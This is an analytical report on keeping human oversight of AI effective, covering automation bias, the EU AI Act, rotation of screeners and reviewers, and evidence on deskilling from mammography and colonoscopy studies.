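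The robot still helped a great deal overall. If people working alone missed the other defects at the same rate as these five, they would let about 15 of the 96 through. A person who accepts the robot's correct marks and finds an average of 3.3 of the five it missed lets through fewer than two. The loss of attention means that about one more defect gets through, which may be acceptable on a circuit board but not if the defects the machine misses are the most dangerous ones.

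### Replacing much of the second reading in Sweden

Breast screening offers the best field evidence on replacing part of a second human check with AI. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to that procedure or to an AI-supported one between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the AI-supported reading worked:

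1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists had instructions to reveal the marks only after reading the images themselves, a form of deciding before seeing the AI's answer. They could see the risk score from the start, however.
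4. If an examination was among the riskiest 1%, the radiologist was supposed to call the woman back for tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.
5. Radiologists in both groups could refer difficult cases to a meeting where two of them decided together.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between one screening and the next, including some that the screening missed.

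| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

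With AI support, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out a 20% increase, the limit set in advance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already started using the method.

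One plausible explanation is that an AI and a radiologist miss different cancers more often than two radiologists do, which would make the AI a more useful addition than a second radiologist. The trial can't confirm this because it simultaneously changed the number of readers, the marks on the images and the rule for calling women back. It also measured what happened to the women but not how far radiologists deferred to the AI. Radiologists who saw a low score may well have searched less carefully, but if so, the harm was too small to outweigh the gains.

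The trial's design may have kept the radiologists in practice. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group of women to read for, so they spent about half their sessions working without AI. A clinic that used AI in every session might not get quite the same results years later. The trial also does not show whether the additional cancers needed treatment. As Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion*, the trial's outcomes did not include overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

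*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% range 1.00 to 1.09). AI alone was not clearly worse than two radiologists (ratio 0.98, 95% range 0.93 to 1.04), which casts doubt on the assumption that the human reader must be adding something.

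ScreenTrustCAD also included an arrangement that protects radiologists' independence better than MASAI's did. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's result. Any case the AI scored above a set threshold went to a joint meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than conventional reading but saved the two radiologists no work.

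An insurer could copy the arrangement with one officer, who would decide each claim without seeing the AI's recommendation. Software would send any disagreement between her and the AI to a senior colleague. The AI couldn't influence her decision, and she would catch its mistakes whenever she judged the claim correctly. She would have to read each claim in full, so the arrangement suits large payments better than small ones, such as £300 for a burst pipe.

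### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

To address automation bias, the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee certain AI systems be able to know about it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14), and the deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence (Article 26(2)).

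Article 14(4)(b) also requires the provider to enable these overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act mentions no other psychological bias.

The duty applies only to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain products, and systems used in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission has estimated that high-risk systems make up 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market. The classification does not depend on whether a system's design encourages people to over-rely on it.

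Laux and Ruschemeier have three main objections:

- The duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. Automation bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, and its causes include workload, motivation and organisation as well as the design of the software. A vendor can put a warning on the screen, but it can't shorten a claims officer's queue.
- The Act requires awareness of the bias and not a reduction in it. A provider could apparently comply even if overseers went on accepting wrong recommendations as often as before.
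- The duty is hard to enforce. To prove that bias affected a decision, someone has to know what an unbiased person would have decided, and for many decisions nobody does.

The European Parliament had asked for more in an opinion quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier. The opinion called for safety by design and appropriate training, and warned that people who work with automation miss chances to refine their own skills. The recitals of the final Act, which explain its purpose, no longer explicitly recognise the risk of automation bias.

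### Does awareness change what people do?

Skitka's crew experiment is relevant to the second objection because it also varied participants' training in using the aid. Some learned that they could check its instructions, and some learned that they had to. Others learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error it causes and how to prevent them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
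|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.8 |
| "You must check" | 3.3 |
| About automation bias | 2.6 |

Learning about the bias cut these errors by about a third compared with the ordinary training, which supports the idea behind Article 14. Ordering participants to check had no significant effect, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside every instruction. But even participants who had learned about the bias minutes earlier still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions, and none of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that participants missed.

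More recent results are less encouraging. In Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiment, a general notice that AI can make mistakes hardly changed how many errors people accepted while using it. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong AI advice misled doctors who had taken AI literacy training. The trial shows that training doesn't remove the problem, but it doesn't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Skitka's instructions may have worked better than the general notice because they were more detailed. Her participants learned which errors to expect and where to look for the correct information.

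Specific training can help people deal with wrong advice for the length of an experiment, so the claim that awareness has no effect on behaviour is too strong. A general warning does little, and neither training nor a warning has been shown to help people notice what the AI leaves out. A provider that met its duty with a sentence in the manual would probably achieve almost nothing.

There is still a reasonable case for the provision. Explaining automation bias takes little effort, and overseers who know about it have more reason to accept seeded errors or a slower approval screen. Naming the bias in law also makes it harder for a vendor to blame over-reliance entirely on the customer. Because the Act prescribes no method, what counts as adequate can change as research improves.

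Laux and Ruschemeier propose using that flexibility to have harmonised standards, the technical specifications that help companies comply with the Act, refer to the latest research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. A standard could go further and require measurements. Seeded errors would partly solve the problem of proof, because a provider could show how often trained overseers catch them in a trial, and a deployer could repeat the test on its own staff.

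Awareness is also of little use to people who can't act on it. The EDPS warns that operators may hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if it proves right. It gives the example of the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used to set grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. A second officer at the insurer would be in the same position if she could comment on a payment but not stop it.

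## Rotating the people who check

An insurer can change who does the checking instead of adding a second officer. To guard against fading attention, it can move the claims officer to other work for part of the day. Half an hour on the phones may refresh her, but it won't undo a settled habit of agreeing with the AI. To guard against that habit, the insurer can pass her queue to a colleague after some months. The colleague may not have the habit, but will still be just as tired by late afternoon.

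Most of the evidence on changes within a shift comes from airports, where X-ray screeners already rotate between positions and software regularly tests them with fictional threats.

### Why people miss more as time passes

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force radar operators watch a hand move round a dial and report its occasional jumps. Speed, Silva and colleagues recount in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (2015) that the operators began to miss more jumps after 10 to 15 minutes and were at their worst after about half an hour. Short breaks restored their performance, but it got worse when they also had to listen for a phone call.

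Psychologists disagree about why people's performance declines during long checking sessions. Resource theory holds that attention draws on a limited supply, which runs down faster when there is more to process. According to underload theory, monotony leaves people so understimulated that their minds wander. In 2020 Rubinstein proposed dynamic-allocation resource theory (DART) to explain results from search tasks such as X-ray screening. Under DART, people save effort as a session goes on, mostly without realising it, by looking at each image more briefly and more often deciding that it contains no target.

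The last column of the table gives the remedy that each theory suggests, which researchers haven't necessarily tested.

| Explanation | What should happen | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted attention | Detection falls most when work is heavy, and responses slow down | Rest |
| Monotony | Detection falls most when there is little to do | Variety |
| Saving effort | Responses speed up, and people flag fewer items, rightly or wrongly | A slower pace, or a reason to keep looking |

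Mackworth's result may not apply to X-ray screening. In experiments like his, the signal typically lasts less than a second and a half, so anyone who glances away can miss it. But a bag stays on the screen until the screener decides.

### The 20-minute rule

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (European Commission, 2015) normally limits cabin baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review. They must then spend at least ten minutes away from images, often searching bags or helping passengers. The limit applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. Two amendments, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), leave this limit unchanged.

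Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, trace the 20-minute limit to experiments like Mackworth's, but their only source for this is an airport security expert. The limit doesn't come from research on X-ray screening. When Speed and colleagues looked into the matter, American screeners worked for 30 minutes at a time, and the origin of that limit was unclear too.

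Some airports have a practical reason to want longer sessions. They now send their images to a quiet room away from the checkpoint, and staff lose time walking back and forth whenever they rotate.

### An hour without a break

In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) tested whether professional screeners could work for a full hour. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of a simulated screening task, and the other worked straight through. Detection didn't fall in either group. The breaks reduced distress but made no difference to detection.

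Buser's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), reports that the 71 screeners each took the test twice, once with a threat in one out of eight images and once with a threat in half of them. Their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because they had warmed up.

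The screeners' willingness to raise an alarm also changed after the first 20 minutes. They raised fewer false alarms when threats were rarer and more when threats were common. They knew the proportion of threats in advance but apparently had to experience it before they adjusted. Some of what looks like saving effort may therefore be people getting used to how seldom they find anything. A claims officer whose AI is nearly always right could become less willing to question it in the same way, within a morning.

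The simulation was easier than real work because threats were much more common. Even its lower rate of one threat in eight was far above the rate at a checkpoint, where fictional threats appear in about 1–4% of images and real ones almost never. Missing a bomb in the simulation also harmed nobody.

### Four months at an airport

The field study by Buser and colleagues dealt with both problems. At one international airport, they randomly divided the screeners who regularly worked at a checkpoint into two groups. The analysis covers the 41 who completed at least eight sessions. Of these, 22 could screen for up to an hour but had instructions to stop if they felt tired or unfocused, and 19 continued to rotate after about 20 minutes. Both groups worked in a remote room and analysed a total of 436,512 images over four months.

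| | Longer sessions | Usual sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Average session | 34.7 min | 20.8 min |
| Fictional threats detected | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for a manual search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Average time per image | 3.6 s | 3.8 s |

None of the differences in performance was statistically significant. But the study in effect compared 35 minutes with 21, not an hour with 20 minutes. It also involved few people, and their hit rates varied a lot. The 95% range for the difference in hit rate runs from about 4.6 points worse with longer sessions to 4.2 points better, so the study can't rule out a drop that would matter to a security chief.

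Within the longer sessions, the effect of time depended on the workload. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 29* (2023), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, reports that the hit rate didn't fall significantly at the average load of 8.7 images per minute, but at 12.0 images per minute it fell as the session went on. Whatever the load, screeners also became slightly faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search over time.

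This pattern counts against monotony as the explanation, since monotony should hurt performance most when there is little to look at. Depleted attention would explain the fall under heavy load but not why people sped up, while saving effort explains both. However, Rubinstein devised DART to account for the same pattern in similar tasks, so the fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The airport's records also didn't show which rejected bags were harmless, so Buser and colleagues couldn't establish whether screeners got worse at seeing threats or only became less willing to flag them.

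Long sessions may have looked safer than they are because screeners were free to stop. Screeners chose to end 129 of the group's 1,170 sessions early, so the images from minute 50 come disproportionately from people who still felt alert. An airport that made everyone stay for 50 minutes might see a larger decline.

### A steeper fall, and a much smaller one

Meuter and Lacherez (2016), in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, analysed screening sessions of up to 30 minutes at another airport. The hit rate held steady when screeners saw few images. Buser and colleagues report that when screeners saw more than 5.4 images per minute, the hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. Buser's thesis gives the fall as two percentage points, which matches the first 20 minutes but not the full 30. If the larger figure is right, screeners missed 6 in 100 fictional threats at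 the start and 13 in 100 at the end.

Latscha and colleagues had far more data than anyone else, with 642,035 test images. They too found that the hit rate fell with time and fell faster on busy days, but the decline was tiny. The table shows hit rates calculated from their statistical model. Each row except the one on the workplace compares values one standard deviation below and above the average.

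| Comparison | Lower hit rate | Higher hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Late or early in a session | 86.6% | 87.2% |
| Busy or quiet day | 86.7% | 87.1% |
| Noisy checkpoint or quiet room | 86.9% | 88.1% |
| Weaker or stronger screener | 80% | 92% |

The difference in performance between a weaker and a stronger screener is about 20 times the difference between early and late in a session. Moving to a quiet room also affected performance more than time in the session did, though it didn't slow the decline.

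The two results are easier to reconcile than they appear. Latscha and colleagues left out sessions longer than 25 minutes, and most of the fall that Meuter and Lacherez found came after 20 minutes. Latscha and colleagues also had only a daily average for workload, which would hide a very busy 15 minutes. Their data show that little goes wrong under the current rule, but not what would happen without it.

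Adrian Schwaninger, who co-wrote the simulation, the field study and the large analysis, chairs CASRA, which supplies training software to airport security companies. Swiss public bodies funded the field study and the large analysis, and nothing suggests that the results are wrong. However, the decline was steepest in the independent analysis.

### Rotating by clock, workload or person

Figures from Meuter and Lacherez allow a rough estimate of how much shorter sessions help under heavy load. If the hit rate falls in a straight line between the reported points, screeners miss an average of 8.2% of threats in a 30-minute session and 7.0% in a 20-minute one, so they catch about 1.2 more threats in every 100 when sessions are shorter. An airport may well think that worth the extra handovers when the threat is a bomb. Under ordinary load, the field study found no clear benefit to justify them.

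A limit that tightens only when work is heavy would interrupt fewer people. In the field study, only 15% of images came at times of high load. But each employer would need to set its own threshold for heavy work, because the average pace in that study, 8.7 images per minute, would have counted as heavy at the airport that Meuter and Lacherez studied. The limit would also tighten during the busiest hours, when a manager has nobody to spare. Slowing the flow of work may be better than rotating people faster, because heavy load lowered the average hit rate as well as making it decline faster.

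Individual performance makes the biggest difference, but it is a poor trigger for rotation. Buser found that measuring one screener with minimum reliability takes around 100 test images. At the rate screeners with usual sessions saw these images, that takes about nine weeks. For a claims officer who gets 20 seeded errors a quarter, reaching 100 would take 15 months. A manager can use such results to choose whom to train, or perhaps to set each person's session length, but not to decide who needs relieving on a given afternoon.

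Specialisation would keep the strongest screeners on the X-ray machine for more of the day. Speed and colleagues designed a two-hour test for about 240 American officers, partly to help decide whether officers should keep rotating through all six checkpoint duties. Their paper describes the method but reports no results.

People can also decide for themselves when to stop. The 15 screeners who answered a survey after the field study found it hard to continue after 39 minutes on average, and thought about 32 minutes was ideal. Buser and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 to 40 minutes. CASRA advises any airport that extends its sessions to monitor detection carefully, which is sensible because people don't always notice their own lapses. For example, the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot rated their effort as high while they missed more defects.

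### From baggage to AI output

No well-known trial has tested rotating the operators of an AI system, either within a shift or over months. Mitchell and colleagues suggest changing an operator's task after they miss a seeded error, but this is untested. Any advice on rotating these operators therefore relies on evidence from other kinds of work.

Someone who approves an AI agent's commands does a job much like a screener's. She makes hundreds of quick decisions, nearly all of the items are harmless, and each one stays on the screen until she answers. The effect of workload seems likely to carry over. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with such an effect, but nobody tried giving them a change of task.

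A claims officer's work is more varied than a screener's. She spends minutes on each file, while a screener spends under four seconds on an image, and she answers the phone between files. Speed and colleagues cite a review which noted that inspectors in many industries inspect for only 5 to 15 minutes at a time because other duties interrupt them. An officer whose work is already this varied may gain little from a rotation schedule. If the insurer later gave the phone calls to another AI system, she would lose that variety, and a schedule might become worthwhile.

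The screening studies also can't show whether people rely more on an AI as a session goes on, because the screeners worked without one. There is reason to suspect that they do, since accepting the answer on the screen is the easiest way to save effort, and Buser and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on automation when their workload was high. If that happens in a claims office, over-reliance should rise and review times should fall towards the end of a busy session.

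Expertise could weaken the effect. The breast-screening specialists studied by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues kept finding cancers at the same rate through long sessions. The field evidence is thin, however. The same researchers count only four studies from real workplaces among 608 on declining vigilance indexed in the medical database Medline. One found that radar operators' vigilance declined after 30 minutes when they were looking for submarines and after 45 when they were looking for aircraft, and another found no decline among 16 radar operators. The count leaves out Meuter and Lacherez, which would bring it to five.

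An insurer could test short rotations on its own staff fairly cheaply. It would randomly assign officers to change tasks every 45 minutes or every three hours, and plant errors and known correct recommendations throughout the day. It should also record how many claims each officer handles per hour, because any improvement might come from reviewing fewer claims rather than from changing tasks.

### Replacing a reviewer after months

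The airport studies offer little support for replacing screeners after a few months. In the field study, the hit rate rose over the four months in the group with longer sessions and showed no clear change in the other group. But screeners who work without AI advice can't gradually come to defer to it, as a claims officer can.

Company auditing has the longest history of deliberately replacing reviewers. EU law generally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after ten years, and US law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to hand over after five. These rules are meant to prevent auditors from getting to know a client so well that they stop questioning it.

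Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied China, where individual partners must rotate. Auditors required corrections to the accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. A newcomer may see things the old partner had stopped noticing. The improvement before the handover suggests that people also check more carefully when they know a successor will soon read their files.

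In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) studied Italy, where companies had to change the whole audit firm. They found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. A new firm has to learn the client's business from the beginning, whereas a new partner works with colleagues who already know it. That difference may explain why the two studies had opposite results, though they also used different measures in different countries.

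Auditing is an imperfect guide to AI oversight. Auditors depend on fees from the companies they check, so a new auditor, who is less beholden to the client, may be stricter. A claims officer has no such financial tie to her AI system. The loss of case knowledge through rotation applies more directly to AI oversight. A new officer won't know which builder pads his quotes or which policy wording has caused trouble before, and until she learns, she may rely on the AI more than her predecessor did.

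How often to replace people depends on how fast newcomers learn and how fast veterans drift. Suppose an experienced officer with no drift catches 80% of seeded errors. Inexperience lowers a newcomer's hit rate by 15 percentage points in her first month, 10 in her second, 5 in her third and none after that. Drift lowers every officer's rate by one or two points for each month after her first. The table shows the average hit rate over an officer's whole stay.

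| Replaced after | Drift of 1 point a month | Drift of 2 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 69% | 68% |
| 6 months | 72.5% | 70% |
| 12 months | 72% | 66.5% |

With slow drift, it hardly matters whether the insurer replaces people after six months or twelve. With faster drift, waiting a year loses 3.5 points. Replacing people every three months is a poor choice at the slower rate and no better than second best at the faster one, because the team always includes too many beginners. With no drift, every replacement would do harm. Nobody has measured the rate of drift over months of real work, so an insurer can only guess which interval is best.

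Even a well-chosen interval can remove only the part of the AI's influence that builds up slowly. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, earlier practice without the AI didn't stop people from adopting its mistake. A replacement who has spent the past year working with the same AI in another department would bring the habit with her. The insurer would need someone who had been working without it, and few such people will remain if every department uses the system.

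If an insurer does replace reviewers, it can stagger the changes so that part of the team always knows the open cases. It could also draw lots to decide who moves first. Over the next few months, it could check whether the newcomers catch more seeded errors and reject fewer correct recommendations than the officers still waiting to move.

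## Alternating AI-assisted and unaided work

An insurer can also keep the claims officer in her job but have her work without the AI some of the time. She might decide every tenth claim without a recommendation, or work without the AI on Fridays. She would then keep practising the whole task, from opening the file to reaching a decision, and the insurer could use her unaided decisions as a baseline for judging how the AI affects her.

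Measuring people's unaided work can reveal harm from AI assistance. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers judged 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median hit rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. A clinic that looked only at assisted readings wouldn't know that its readers could have found more of these cancers.

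The officer's unaided work is a flawed baseline, though, because months with the AI may have changed it. In the earlier example of Wang and Baiocchi's four groups, officers who always had the AI scored ten points higher than those who had just lost it, but only four points higher than those who never had it, so using the first comparison would overstate the AI's benefit. The insurer should test its officers before introducing the AI, and ideally keep testing a few who never use it, whose results would show how much skills change for other reasons, such as experience.

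### Ten minutes of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a ten-minute return to unaided work. In three 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator, participants kept the aircraft on track, managed its fuel and supervised an automated system that watched the engines. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task and then handed it back. In another group, only people who had been supervising the system poorly did so.

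Both arrangements improved people's monitoring of the automation. The experiment ended about 40 minutes after the manual spell, so it could not show how long the benefit would have lasted. Ten minutes of manual work is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so it more likely made people more attentive or reminded them what a fault looks like.

An insurer could copy either version by having all its officers work without the AI for half an hour, or only those who miss seeded errors. The targeted version interrupts fewer people, but the insurer has to identify the right ones, which is difficult with only twenty seeded errors a quarter.

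### The fall in unaided detection in Poland

The best-known evidence that using AI weakens unaided work comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate, a standard measure of a doctor's performance, is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems help by marking possible growths on the screen.

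*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date. Nineteen doctors performed 795 unaided colonoscopies in roughly the three months before the system arrived and 648 in the three months after. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

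If AI caused this drop, alternating aided and unaided work did not prevent it, since doctors still did nearly half of the procedures without AI after it was introduced. But there are several reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill.

The patients changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which allowed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list for diagnostic colonoscopies. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues point out that more of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas. But the later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people tend to have fewer. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of the later patients.

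The results with AI add to the doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same device raised detection by about 20%. If it did so here, the doctors' unaided rate with the later patients should have been about 21% (25.3 ÷ 1.2), close to the actual 22.4%. A change in patients could therefore explain both results without any loss of skill. A loss of skill that also harmed the doctors' assisted work could explain them too, so the figures don't show which happened.

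The fall was also surprisingly fast, given that the doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and the analysis includes only about 39 AI-assisted procedures per doctor. They may have become less attentive when the AI was off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, that doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible without it. But the study didn't record how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important because inspection time can strongly affect detection.

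Any loss seems to have involved the less dangerous growths. After they started using AI, the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, and eight cancers compared with six. The study is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it gives a poor estimate of how much skill doctors lose by using AI.

### Three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports a more reassuring result from one Japanese hospital, which used AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms from January 2021 to December 2023. The study compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Fifty-three doctors took part, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

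Okumura and colleagues tracked unaided work with a cumulative sum, a running score that shows whether the success rate is above or below an acceptable level. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived got better at unaided detection. The others showed no significant change. An earlier report on the same study, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), gives an overall detection rate of 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without.

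Three years is long enough for a gradual loss to appear, but doctors can also improve through experience in that time. If a doctor gained four points from experience and lost three because of the AI, the unaided rate would still rise by one point. Separating these effects would require a comparison with similar doctors who never used AI, which the study lacked. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. It welcomes the result, but wrongly says that the fall in the Polish study occurred mainly among less experienced doctors, when all 19 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

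Differences in how the doctors divided their work don't explain why the two studies disagree. Whether a doctor had AI depended on the date in Poland and on the room in Japan. In both places, about half the procedures were unaided, and the Japanese team confirms in its *Reply to Henry and East* that the doctors worked both ways throughout. Alternation may have helped in Japan, but it doesn't guarantee stable results.

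Differences in patient selection and study length are more likely explanations. About two-thirds of the Japanese patients came for screening or after a stool test, while the Polish analysis covered diagnostic colonoscopies. A sudden change in patients can distort a comparison of two three-month periods, as may have happened in Poland. Over three years, learning can hide a loss. Both results could be right if doctors' attention drops soon after AI is introduced and later recovers.

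### After the AI is gone

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) separated assisted and unaided work more clearly. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, including an adenoma.

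| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. They suggest the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, a long unaided period might work better than alternating days, but nobody has compared the two.

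The Norwegian study could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% range includes a fall of about five percentage points. The study also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, and the fall in Poland seems to have come from less serious growths, many of which may have been that small. Three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase.

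The Polish doctors averaged 42 colonoscopies before the AI's arrival and 34 after, so few that it is almost impossible to measure one doctor's skill this way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, researchers would need about 825 colonoscopies in each period. A hospital that wants to know whether a particular doctor is losing skill therefore needs a test with known answers.

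AI might affect people who train with it differently from experts who adopt it later. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later independent work than doctors who had trained without it. But the study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

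### Giving up sooner without AI

Randomised experiments give stronger evidence that using AI can harm unaided performance, although they resemble ordinary work much less. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports a series of trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved people's results while they had it, but once they had to work alone, they did significantly worse and were more likely to give up.

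Liu suggests that AI leads people to expect immediate answers, so they miss the experience of working through a difficulty. That expectation could also undermine scheduled unaided practice. If the claims officer works without the AI on Fridays but gets stuck on a complicated claim and sets it aside until Monday, she avoids the part of the job she most needs to practise. The insurer should make her finish each unaided claim before she uses the AI again, and check whether she postpones more claims on Fridays than on other days.

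Giving up sooner is also different from forgetting how to do a task. Encouragement may restore a person's persistence, but someone who has forgotten the policy rules needs retraining. An employer could tell which problem a person has by rewarding correct unaided answers and seeing whether performance recovers.

Practice before using AI may offer little protection either, since Vicente and Matute's participants still adopted the AI's mistake after practising. Unaided work can maintain a skill, but people may still not use it when the AI has already given them an answer.

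### Schedules of unaided practice

Several medical groups recommend scheduled work without AI. In a letter that shares its title with the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose switching the AI off during some routine work or simulations, and auditing doctors' assisted and unaided performance separately. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter published alongside it, suggest periodic sessions without AI for trainees. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, also recommends practice without AI.

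Van de Sande and colleagues don't regard every loss of practice as harmful. A doctor who no longer has to scan every video frame for growths may spend more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or wrong. An insurer could apply the same test and let its officer stop adding up invoices by hand, provided she can still recognise an implausible story.

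Aviation has faced this problem for longer, because autopilots do much of the flying. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually when conditions were suitable. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a 2016 paper by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that excessive automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. This evidence supports the reason for the advice, but it doesn't show how much manual flying pilots need or whether the advice has improved their skills.

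No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people who work with AI to different amounts of unaided practice and then tested their skills months later. In both the Polish and Japanese studies, about half of the work was unaided, so they can't show whether a tenth would be enough or whether even half is too little. An insurer with a hundred officers could run such a trial by randomly assigning them to work without the AI on none, a tenth or half of their claims, and giving them all the same unaided test every three months.

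### What unaided cases cost

If AI improves results, people whose cases are handled without it may get worse service. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the health system for US military veterans. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 sites that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 sites without it. The AI sites therefore gained 4.9 percentage points relative to the others.

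This comparison also avoids a weakness that Budzyń and colleagues suspect in many trials. If doctors who have used AI become worse without it, a trial that compares their assisted and unaided work will exaggerate the benefit. In Poland, AI-assisted detection was 2.9 points higher than unaided detection in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than detection before the AI arrived. The veterans' hospitals had comparison sites where the devices weren't available, so the unaided results from those sites shouldn't have this problem.

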